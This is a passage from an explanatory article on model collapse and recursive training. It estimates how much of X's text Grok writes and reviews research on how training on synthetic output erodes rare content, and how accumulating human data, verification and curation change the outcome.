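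The Grok account's share is well below the 2 percent in the earlier examples. If posts from X made up 5 percent of a training corpus, Grok's replies would be about 0.02 percent of it at the autumn 2025 average. Other accounts post more AI-written text than the Grok account does, but much of it comes from ChatGPT and other models. Only the text that Grok wrote is part of the platform loop, and Pangram's rates do not show how much of it there is.

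### Why the share in training could be different

Synthetic text could make up a much larger or smaller share of a training set than of the site, depending on how engineers select posts. Suppose, for example, that the latest year supplies a tenth of the text in X's archive and is 5 percent synthetic, while everything older is 0.5 percent synthetic. The whole archive is then just under 1 percent synthetic. If engineers sample posts from the latest year at five times the rate of older ones, to keep the model up to date, the training set is about 2.1 percent synthetic.

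Quality filters can raise it further. If a filter keeps AI text k times as often as human text, a share of p becomes

kp / (1 − p + kp)

The filter in the earlier example had a k of 3. Applied to all AI text, it would raise a 2.1 percent share to about 6 percent, roughly six times the share in the archive.

A minimum post length could have a similar effect. In the table's third row, other accounts' AI text is about 4 percent of all tokens, and all of it is in posts of at least 50 words. A developer who dropped every shorter post as too fragmentary would raise that share to 10 percent without selecting for AI text. Engineers could also lower the share by removing the Grok account's replies or relying more on older posts.

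## Why training on one's own output loses rare content

In the replacing regime, human posts train the first model, and each later model trains only on text from the one before it. X is far from this, since people still write most of its new text. Researchers study this regime because it is the simplest and harshest case, which makes the causes of the damage easiest to see.

The usual name for the damage is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the original distribution, which contains rare words, facts, styles and opinions. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. But definitions differ, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj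 and Khandavally, 2024) counts a model as collapsed once it permanently forgets a single word.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. The main one comes from finite samples. A model generates a limited number of texts, which leave out some of the rare content it could have produced, so the next model is not trained on that content. This error would vanish if the sample were infinitely large.

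Limited model capacity causes errors even with unlimited data. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can only represent one bell curve. The best single curve puts a lot of probability in the empty space between the clusters, so the model generates examples that nobody would have written. On its own, this error would occur only once, because a second model trained on the first model's output could fit it perfectly, since that output already follows a single bell curve.

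The third source of error is imperfect training. Even a model with enough capacity and data may end up with the wrong parameters, because the training procedure favors some solutions over others. The 2023 preprint *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues) listed only two sources and did not separate training errors from capacity errors.

The settings used to generate text can remove rare content too. Chatbots often run at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that low temperatures and tight cut-offs prune rare text from the next training set. If the rarer of two possible tokens has a probability of 10 percent, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power of 1/0.8, which lowers that probability to 6 percent. Even if each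 new model learned the frequencies exactly from unlimited samples, running at the same temperature would lower the probability to about 3 percent after two rounds and about 0.1 percent after five.

### A view found in one post in 10,000

Suppose one in 10,000 posts expresses a certain view, and a first model reproduces that frequency exactly. Engineers draw 10,000 posts from it to train a second model. Each post has a 0.9999 chance of not expressing the view, so the chance that none of them does is

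0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A simple model that only copies the frequencies in its training data can then never produce the view again. A neural network gives some probability to text it has never seen, and it might produce the view by recombining other posts. But it would rarely do so, and the next sample could easily miss the view again.

The view has a 37 percent chance of appearing in the sample exactly once, an 18 percent chance of appearing twice and an 8 percent chance of appearing more often, so its frequency may change even if it survives. If it appears twice, the second model produces it twice as often, which makes it safer in the next round. Averaged over many separate chains of models, the frequency stays at one in 10,000, because the few chains in which the view spreads make up for the many that lose it. If the chains run for long enough, the view takes over completely in one chain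 out of 10,000 and disappears from all the others.

Suresh and colleagues worked out how fast this happens. If the original data contain a word λ times, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

The time it takes for a word to disappear is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. The table uses the paper's more exact formula for rare items.

| Occurrences in the original data | Chance of surviving 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
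|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

On a platform as large as X, sampling alone is unlikely to eliminate a view expressed in one post in 10,000, since about 14,000 of the roughly 140 million original posts and replies each day would express it. Finite samples are more likely to lose facts that only a handful of posts mention, such as the opening date of a small town's bridge. More common minority views are at greater risk from limited model capacity, imperfect training and low sampling temperatures, which more data does not fix.

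A developer would also want a warning before rare content disappears completely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast when a model's coverage of rare content will drop below a set fraction of its original level. It allows for coverage to recover in a later round of training, which can happen as long as the content has not vanished.

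### How the spread of a whole population shrinks

Some traits of posts vary along a scale, such as how blunt they are. Suppose bluntness scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². In each round, engineers draw n posts from the current model and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable, which is also the principle behind pretraining. The fitted variance is

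s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the sample. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so this formula comes out slightly too low. On average it gives (n − 1)/n of the true variance, and after k rounds the average variance is

σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^k

After 100 rounds, about 37 percent is left with n = 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about 99 percent is left with n = 10,000.

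The average variance is higher than the variance in most chains because a few chains in which the variance grows pull it up. With n = 100, the median chain has only about 13 percent of its variance left after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last model's posts would all be about equally blunt, and they might be noticeably blunter or politer than the average human post.

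Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) proved this, as did Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. With this correction, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The variance still shrinks over many rounds because a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. For example, a fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the starting value. With n = 100, the median chain has about 36 percent of its original variance left after 100 rounds.

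These proofs cover only strict replacing, though they are sometimes quoted as if they applied to any model that trains on some synthetic text. In Shumailov and colleagues' theory, the shares of original and older data are zero, as their *Author Correction* (2025) confirmed by fixing a mislabelled symbol. The proofs also provide little information about speed. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds until the spread nearly disappears grows roughly in proportion to n, so collapse through sampling error alone would be very slow at the scale of a commercial training run.

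### The first experiments, on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues first tried the loop on simple models. They fitted a mixture of two bell curves to two clusters of points, drew 1,000 new points from it, refitted it to those points and repeated the process. By round 50 the fit was clearly wrong, and by round 2,000 the points had nearly shrunk to a single spot. They also trained a series of small image models called variational autoencoders on handwritten digits. By the twentieth generation, the images looked like a blend of all the digits.

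For language, they used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which was small even at the time. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic data set as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

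The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a value of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. They still did much better than the model before any fine-tuning, so they had kept part of what they learned. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round and saw only minor losses.

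Over successive generations, more of the generated text consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. Passages that the first model would almost never have produced also became more common. These were errors that later models had learned from earlier ones. In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a muddled but relevant passage on Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

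Repetition of this kind is a common fault in small language models, so the researchers tested whether it caused the collapse. They penalized repeated phrases during generation. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the models avoided repeats by producing worse continuations.

The experiment generated text with beam search, which probably made the losses larger. Beam search keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, five in this case, and discards the rest. This removes much of the tail of the distribution before retraining begins, so the experiment does not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the search. Chatbots normally sample their tokens, which preserves more variety. The 2023 preprint reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models, a more cautious claim than many later accounts of it make.

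Alemohammad and colleagues trained chains of image models, each model from scratch. The first model in one chain trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and the first in another trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later model trained on the same number of images generated by the model before it. They measured quality as the share of generated images that looked like real ones, and diversity as the share of real images that the model's output covered.

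When the researchers sampled without any preference for good-looking images, quality and diversity both fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew more visible with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the researchers instead favored typical, high-quality images, as practitioners often do, the digits stayed legible, but diversity fell faster, until the model produced little more than one version of each digit. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.

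The second result is more relevant to chatbots, which companies tune to produce clean, typical answers. If a chatbot were repeatedly trained on its own answers of this kind, its text would probably stay readable but lose variety, and users would have less reason to complain than if the text became garbled.

### What early and late collapse look like in text

In early collapse, a chatbot's answers remain fluent and may even seem better edited. The gaps appear when someone asks about an obscure footballer or a local custom, or wants a joke in dialect. A benchmark of mostly common questions could miss these gaps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that performance on rare names and other rare material declines early. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, similarly reports that language models can remain fluent while becoming less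 factually accurate. It also cites theoretical work showing that collapse cuts off the tail of the distribution instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly.

On X, early collapse might look like replies that all open the same way, or that give the two best-known positions in a dispute and never a third. Neither pattern would prove that a platform loop was responsible, because post-training can make a chatbot formulaic even if none of its old posts are in the data. To identify the cause, an outsider would need to compare several versions of Grok and know what each one trained on.

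Late collapse is easy to notice because the text repeats itself, wanders off the subject or consists of endless lists. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) followed a language model through 50 generations. When they used only synthetic data, diversity fell steeply and the output shrank to a single point by generation 39. Diversity fell much more slowly when they added enough fresh data in each round. A company would notice such output in its own tests long before generation 39 and would not release the model, so late collapse is unlikely in a commercial chatbot.

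### Which human posts speed up or slow down the drift

The most useful experiments for X are in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), by Kovač, Perez and colleagues. They used two sets of posts from Twitter, two from Reddit and one set of Wikipedia paragraphs. In every generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, to which they kept adding both synthetic and new human texts. This is milder than replacing the human texts with synthetic ones. After 20 generations, they compared the output with the first model's. They measured variety by how much the texts differed in meaning, and had a larger language model grade the texts' quality.

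To find out why some data degraded less than other data, the researchers sorted posts and paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one in which an eighth of the new data was synthetic and one in which a quarter was. Then they looked for properties of the human text that predicted the size of the losses. The table gives the results for all clusters together.

| Property of the human text | Loss of quality | Loss of variety in meaning |
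|---|---|---|
| More varied wording | Larger | Larger |
| Meanings that form one bell-shaped cloud | Larger | Larger |
| Longer texts | Larger | No clear link |
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More varied meanings | Smaller | No clear link |
| More positive tone | Smaller | No clear link |

Varied wording was the most consistent predictor, plausibly because a large vocabulary contains many rare words, which are the easiest to lose. Posts on X are full of slang, names and misspellings, and many would be rated low quality, which should speed up the drift. But they are also short and cover a huge range of subjects, which should slow it down. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is stronger. It also found only correlations, so changing one property of a data set might not have the effect the table suggests.

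*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the benefit of varied meanings. Vats and colleagues retrained image models from scratch on their own output. Handwritten digits became repetitive but stayed recognizable, while varied photographs lost most of their recognizable objects within five rounds and turned into textures or blobs of color. One possible explanation is that the model was too weak to represent the photographs well in the first place, whereas Kovač and colleagues started with language models already trained on a great deal of varied text.

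Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mix of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and had them write each kind of text separately. The properties of one kind had little effect on the others. Only three of the 21 statistically significant links crossed from one kind to another. If this holds for much larger models, a platform loop on X would affect how Grok writes posts more than how it writes, say, an encyclopedia entry.

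Political opinions also drifted when the researchers trained models on tweets by US senators, in five mixtures ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced the most extreme ones on both sides, while the shares of more moderate partisan tweets hardly changed. The overall balance shifted as well. The average became less partisan when the original tweets leaned strongly to either side, but a moderate left-wing lean grew stronger and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one.

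### What survives repeated transmission

Linguists have long studied a similar process in people. In iterated learning experiments, one person learns a small artificial language and reproduces it for the next person, who does the same. Irregular and unpredictable features tend to disappear. In mathematical models of this process, the language ends up reflecting the learners' expectations, regardless of how it started. This may help explain the political drift, since the base models' existing leanings influenced every round.

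Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same pattern in two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers used these to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. Because no fine-tuned parameters carried over between generations, any change they measured came from the data. The figures that follow are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral gave similar results.

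Rare sentence patterns lost the most diversity. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of patterns had kept 32 percent of its original diversity, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. A pattern's function in conversation also affected how long it lasted. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions or "It was the mayor who lied", lasted 4.2 generations on average. Passives, comparatives and similar forms lasted 6.1 generations, and basic sentence structures lasted 8.7.

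The models replaced irregular verb forms with regular ones in the same order. They had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" was still correct in 94 percent of cases at the end. Irregular forms in English fell by 43 percent. German and Turkish also became more regular.

Rhetorical questions are much more common in arguments on X than in the general text that Guo and colleagues started from, so they might last longer in a model trained on posts. The order in which features disappeared still suggests where to look for early damage. Much of a social platform's tone comes from emphasis, irony and pointed questions, and a model could lose much of this while its grammar stayed perfect.

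The models also became more systematic at first. Their score for how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who tested only the first few generations might have concluded that the loop was helping. Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages in each round made no real difference, but keeping the 70 percent that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content held the score at 0.48. What happens to the text between generations can therefore matter as much as the retraining.

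Text can also lose content when a model rewrites it repeatedly without retraining. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts from one AI to the next 100 times and had people read either the original or the final version. Readers found the final versions more polished and more credible, although they contained fewer accurate facts, a narrower range of perspectives and less emotion. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated rewriting by a fixed model can also make sentences more diverse, depending on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

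## What fresh human posts change

The models that deteriorated most in the replacing regime never trained on human text again after the first round. X has a large archive of older human posts, and people add more every day. Old and new human posts both limit the damage, but they protect a model's average performance more than its handling of rare content.

### Keeping the old data

In the accumulating regime, engineers add each model's output to all the earlier data and train the next model on everything. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with replacing in linear regression, where a model estimates d coefficients from T noisy examples. The first model trains on real examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model trains on those. After n models, the average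 squared error on real data is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first formula comes from earlier work, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the second. When data accumulates, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the estimate 1/n as much as it would if the batch were the only data, and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The hundredth model's error is 100 times the first model's when new data replaces the old, but 1.63 times when data accumulates.

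A larger training set does not by itself stop the error from growing. If each model trains on as much data as in the accumulating regime, but the latest model generated all of it, the error grows without limit, with the logarithm of n, and reaches about 5.2 times its first value after 100 models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that the number of samples must grow even faster to prevent collapse if the estimates are biased.

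Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The table shows the average penalty per token on held-out stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulating | Fourth model, replacing |
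|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When data accumulated, the penalty fell slightly, probably because the later models trained on more text and for more steps. But extra training does not explain the whole difference, because the 9-million-parameter model's penalty rose to 2.18 when it trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories.

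Image models gave a less reassuring result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of celebrities, and the error kept rising even when they added generated images to the old data, though much more slowly than when they replaced the old data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories, so keeping the old data protected common features better than rare ones.

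None of these experiments added new real data after the first round. X does receive new human posts, so in that respect its situation is better than in the accumulating regime.

### A small synthetic share with a lasting error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that a synthetic share as low as 1 percent can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In the simplest version of their theory, a model estimates d coefficients from n examples, a share p of which are synthetic. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far its answers are from the true ones. For large n, the error is about

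σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below the second term. If σ² and c² are both 1 and a tenth of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.01. The two terms are equal at 100 examples per coefficient, and from there even unlimited data could only halve the error. If 1 percent of the data is synthetic, the second term is only 0.0001, and the model needs 10,000 examples per coefficient before the two terms are equal.

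*Strong Model Collapse* differs from the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly in the kind of error it considers. In their theory, each model's errors are random, so they partly cancel out over successive batches. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic examples share one systematic error, which more examples do not reduce. Grok plausibly makes both kinds. Each version might give a different wrong date, while a habit from post-training, such as always presenting the same two sides of a dispute, could persist through many versions.

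The two groups also judge success differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still reduces it. The same experiment can pass the first test and fail the second. After 100 rounds of accumulating data in linear regression, the training set is 100 times its original size, but the error has risen to 1.63 times its original level. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to roughly a hundredth of that original level.

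Dohmatob and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on a mixture of original and synthetic children's stories. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the model improved more slowly as the training set grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point. When they trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

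*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a larger study of a single round of pretraining, found that the kind of synthetic text matters. Most of the benefits came from text that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch often made performance worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Grok's replies fit neither category neatly, since they may restate posts or pages but also add new claims.

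*Strong Model Collapse* also covers a case much closer to a live platform. In every round, a new model trains on a share p of the previous model's output and on real data for the rest. The synthetic data now improve when the model does, so c² is no longer fixed. If E is the error from training on the same number of entirely real examples, the error eventually settles at about

E / (1 − p²)

This ceiling is 1 percent above E if a tenth of the data is synthetic, and a third above E if half is. As p approaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the error grows with every round, as it does under replacing. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) similarly found that developers have to choose the amount of synthetic data carefully even when they also train on real data.

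### What researchers mean by collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the average error, which may increase at all, increase catastrophically, or grow without limit. Four concern the output, which may lose its variety, lose its tail of rare cases, lose or blur together whole categories, or include things the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data, which is the main concern of *Strong Model Collapse*.

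Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph shows collapse. In each round, Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic faces to a fixed set of real ones, and their image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the leveling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

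Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to assume data accumulates, because people don't delete existing online content after training a model. They expect no catastrophic failure in large models that pretrain on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. But they expect such models to lose some rare content, and think it is unclear how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so their review is not neutral, but they concede the loss of rare content, which is the point that matters most for minority views on X.

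Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a middle case, in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. This is closer to what a company with a limited computing budget does. The error seemed to stabilize in experiments, though nobody had proved that it must. Their forecast covers pretraining, and they acknowledge that other settings may differ. Post-training is the important exception for X, because its data sets are much smaller and developers can build them largely from recent conversations with the chatbot.

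Researchers had not agreed on a general definition of collapse by December 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). The evidence suggests that sudden failure is unlikely while a model keeps training on plenty of human text, but a fluent model with a low average error may still have lost rare content or kept a systematic error.

### Checking synthetic text before reuse

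Engineers can check synthetic text and keep the good parts, instead of keeping or removing all of it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how reliable the checker, or verifier, has to be.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability p. A verifier keeps each right answer with probability φ and each wrong answer with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the remaining data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

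p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a new model trained on the filtered answers becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a threshold, and gets everything wrong if the share is above it. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50 percent. A verifier that keeps 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones raises it to 80 percent, so even a mediocre verifier can help a great deal. But real training sets are finite, and few posts are simply right or wrong.

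Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with exact answers. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When the model gave a single answer, it was within 1 percent of the truth about 20 percent of the time. When it gave 50 answers, at least one was that accurate 60 percent of the time, but the model could not pick it out. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

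They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then used it to summarize all the articles. A second model, trained on the eighth of these synthetic summaries that overlapped most with the human ones, outperformed a model trained on every human summary. Using Llama 3 to choose the summaries worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 was better at summarizing. Choosing the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 worked better. A company therefore cannot assume that its newest model will judge an older model's posts well.

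The articles that Llama 2 had not seen during fine-tuning also added new information, which may explain why the second model could improve on the first. Grok's public replies have a similar advantage, since each one answers a new post. But verification is harder on X. A program could check a bridge's opening date against a reliable record, but there is no such record of which side of a political argument deserves more space.

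### When a chatbot's own words come back

xAI could avoid some of this checking if it always recognized Grok's earlier output. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study what a text generator can still learn when its own output keeps coming back. Their theory takes the form of a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", which here means an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator must eventually produce only new valid strings. With replay, the opponent can also return anything the generator has produced before, including its mistakes.

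Replay does no harm when a fixed number of different examples is enough for the generator to succeed on every language in the collection. The generator can repeat the first example it sees until it has seen that many, so the opponent has no mistakes to feed back to it. Replay also does no harm for any collection that can be put in a numbered list, if the generator only has to succeed eventually.

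The method for numbered lists ignores any input string that the generator has already produced. The generator also avoids producing certain strings that would distinguish one possible language from another, so if one of these appears later, it must be genuine. In the bridge example, if Grok had never given a date, a post saying 1934 could not be an exact copy of its own claim. Once Grok has posted 1934, later posts with that date are weaker evidence.

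Other versions of the game become impossible with replay. Suppose one possible language contains every positive whole number, and each of the others contains the numbers from 1 up to some limit, plus zero and all the negative numbers. The opponent reveals 1 to 10 and then returns only the generator's output. If the generator continues with 11 and 12, its output is correct in the first language and wrong in the one with a limit of 10, but it receives the same examples in both cases. No generator can guarantee success here after a number of examples that depends only on the language.

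Replay does more harm when the generator has to commit to an entire language instead of producing one string at a time. Even some finite collections of languages then become impossible to generate from.

Racca and colleagues prove all of this mathematically and run no experiments. The opponent in their proofs can choose the worst possible examples, so the results do not show how often a real chatbot would go wrong. The method also needs a complete record of past output and catches only exact copies, so it would miss users' paraphrases of Grok.

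### Many models sharing the same text

Grok also trains on text from other chatbots, which may have trained on text from Grok. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a network in which each model trains on its own real data, with weight 1, and on synthetic data from itself and other models, with weight λ. They prove a condition under which a network already near an equilibrium returns to it after a small disturbance. The condition fails if the disturbance would grow around even one loop of models. They do not prove that every network has an equilibrium.

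A second result limits how different the models can remain. If they exchange data symmetrically and reproduce their training mixtures exactly, then

differences between models ≤ differences between their real data / (1 + λμ)²

where the differences are variances and μ measures how closely connected the network is. For two models that each take half their synthetic data from the other, μ is 1. At equilibrium, the models keep at most 83 percent of the original differences if λ is 0.1, and at most 25 percent if it is 1. Grok could therefore become more like other chatbots even if its own posts were a tiny part of its training data.

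Wei and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and on four image models trained on small photographs, but not on language models. More synthetic data made the images worse, and closer connections between the models generally made them more alike.

Wang treats contamination as an epidemic that spreads between bodies of text and models. Models become "infected" by training on contaminated text, then contaminate more text. Filtering and retraining are the cures, though both text and models can be infected again. Contamination persists if the reproduction number

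R₀ = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

is above 1. Here D stands for data and M for models, β is the rate of infection, γ the rate of recovery, and μ the rate at which old text or models drop out of use. The threshold follows from standard epidemic mathematics. The numbers that Wang puts into the formula are much less certain, and give R₀ values of 1.1, 2.6 and 6.6 in three scenarios.

In the middle scenario, developers clean about 10 percent of contaminated data sets a month. All else equal, they would have to clean about 80 percent a month to bring R₀ down to 1. Wang finds that detecting and removing synthetic text influences R₀ more than any other factor, but this result depends on the ranges assumed for the factors. The assumed cleaning rate, for example, combines a detection rate of about 85 percent for AI text with a guess that about 12 percent of platforms use a detector. An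 R₀ above 1 means only that contamination persists and doesn't imply that models become useless.

Wang also ran chains of GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and Shakespeare. The share of word pairs that were distinct, a simple measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The share of training text that was synthetic mattered more than the number of models it came from. Using several models instead of one helped slightly when all the text was synthetic, but made no difference when only half was.

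### Old and recent posts on X

If xAI sampled X's whole archive evenly, its training on posts would resemble accumulating data. But a chatbot that discusses current events needs recent posts, and the more weight engineers give them, the closer training comes to replacing old data with new.

An extension of the linear regression example shows how much the weighting could matter. In each round, a new batch of posts arrives and engineers train a new model. They give the new batch a weight of r and the previous model's training data the remaining 1 − r. People wrote a share h of the new batch, and the previous model wrote the rest. If the previous model's error is v, measured in multiples of the first model's error, the next model's error is

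(1 − rh)²v + r²

When r is 1 and h is 0, the error rises by 1 each round, as it does in the replacing case. Setting r to 1/n in round n gives the accumulating case.

The average error can hide the loss of rare views, so the table also includes one that every model expresses half as often as it appears in that model's training data. A low sampling temperature or post-training could cause this. The figures are for the hundredth model.

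| Weight of the newest batch | Error, no new human posts | Error, people write 90% | Rare view remaining, no new human posts | Rare view remaining, people write 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (replacing) | 100 | 1.01 | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| Half | 26 | 0.36 | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| A tenth | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.6% | 95% |
| Same as every earlier batch (accumulating) | 1.6 | 0.01 | 11% | 95% |

Without new human posts, accumulating keeps the error low but still loses 89 percent of the rare view in the training data. This is because the ceiling of 1.64 applies to random errors, and a model that always underrepresents the same view makes a systematic one. If people write 90 percent of each new batch, the view settles at about 95 percent of its original frequency under any of the four weightings. The weighting then mainly affects how fast the loss happens. Nearly all of the loss happens in one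 round under replacing, while half of it takes about seven rounds with a weight of a tenth. The weighting has a larger effect while chatbots' share of new posts is still rising, because extra weight on recent posts then also raises the synthetic share of the training data.

The Grok account writes an estimated 0.4 percent of X's new tokens. At that share, the rare view would keep 99.8 percent of its original frequency. The loss could be much larger in post-training. If engineers fine-tuned each new model on a data set like GrokSet, where Grok wrote more than a third of the posts, the view would settle at about 78 percent of its original frequency. These figures assume that reading Grok's posts doesn't change how often people express the view.

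## How ranking and rewards choose what comes back

Selection shifts a model's output in a consistent direction, unlike sampling errors, which change it at random. If the posts that return to training are the ones that drew the most likes or that a reward model scored highest, each generation shifts the same way as the last, and the effects of small preferences add up.

On X, selection could happen at several points. The ranking system influences which posts people see, and so which ones they answer, quote and copy. Users decide which posts to like, and xAI's engineers might then use those likes to choose training data or set rewards, though the company has not disclosed whether they do.

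### The rule for curated retraining

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what repeated selection does to a model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). They started from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. At least one public data set consists of the enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it is training on users' choices.

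In their theory, the model produces K items and a user picks one. Each item x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and the chance of picking it is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K items. With two items, this is the same preference formula that developers use in post-training. The next model trains only on the items that users picked. If K is very large and the model can learn any distribution exactly, then

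new probability of x = old probability of x · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's output)

The division only rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If one text's reward is 1.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, in every round.

Selection is weaker when users have fewer items to choose from. If a rare kind of post has an e^r three times that of any other post, its frequency grows by a factor of 1.5 per round when users pick from two items and by a factor of 2 when they pick from four. The factor approaches 3 only when they pick from many.

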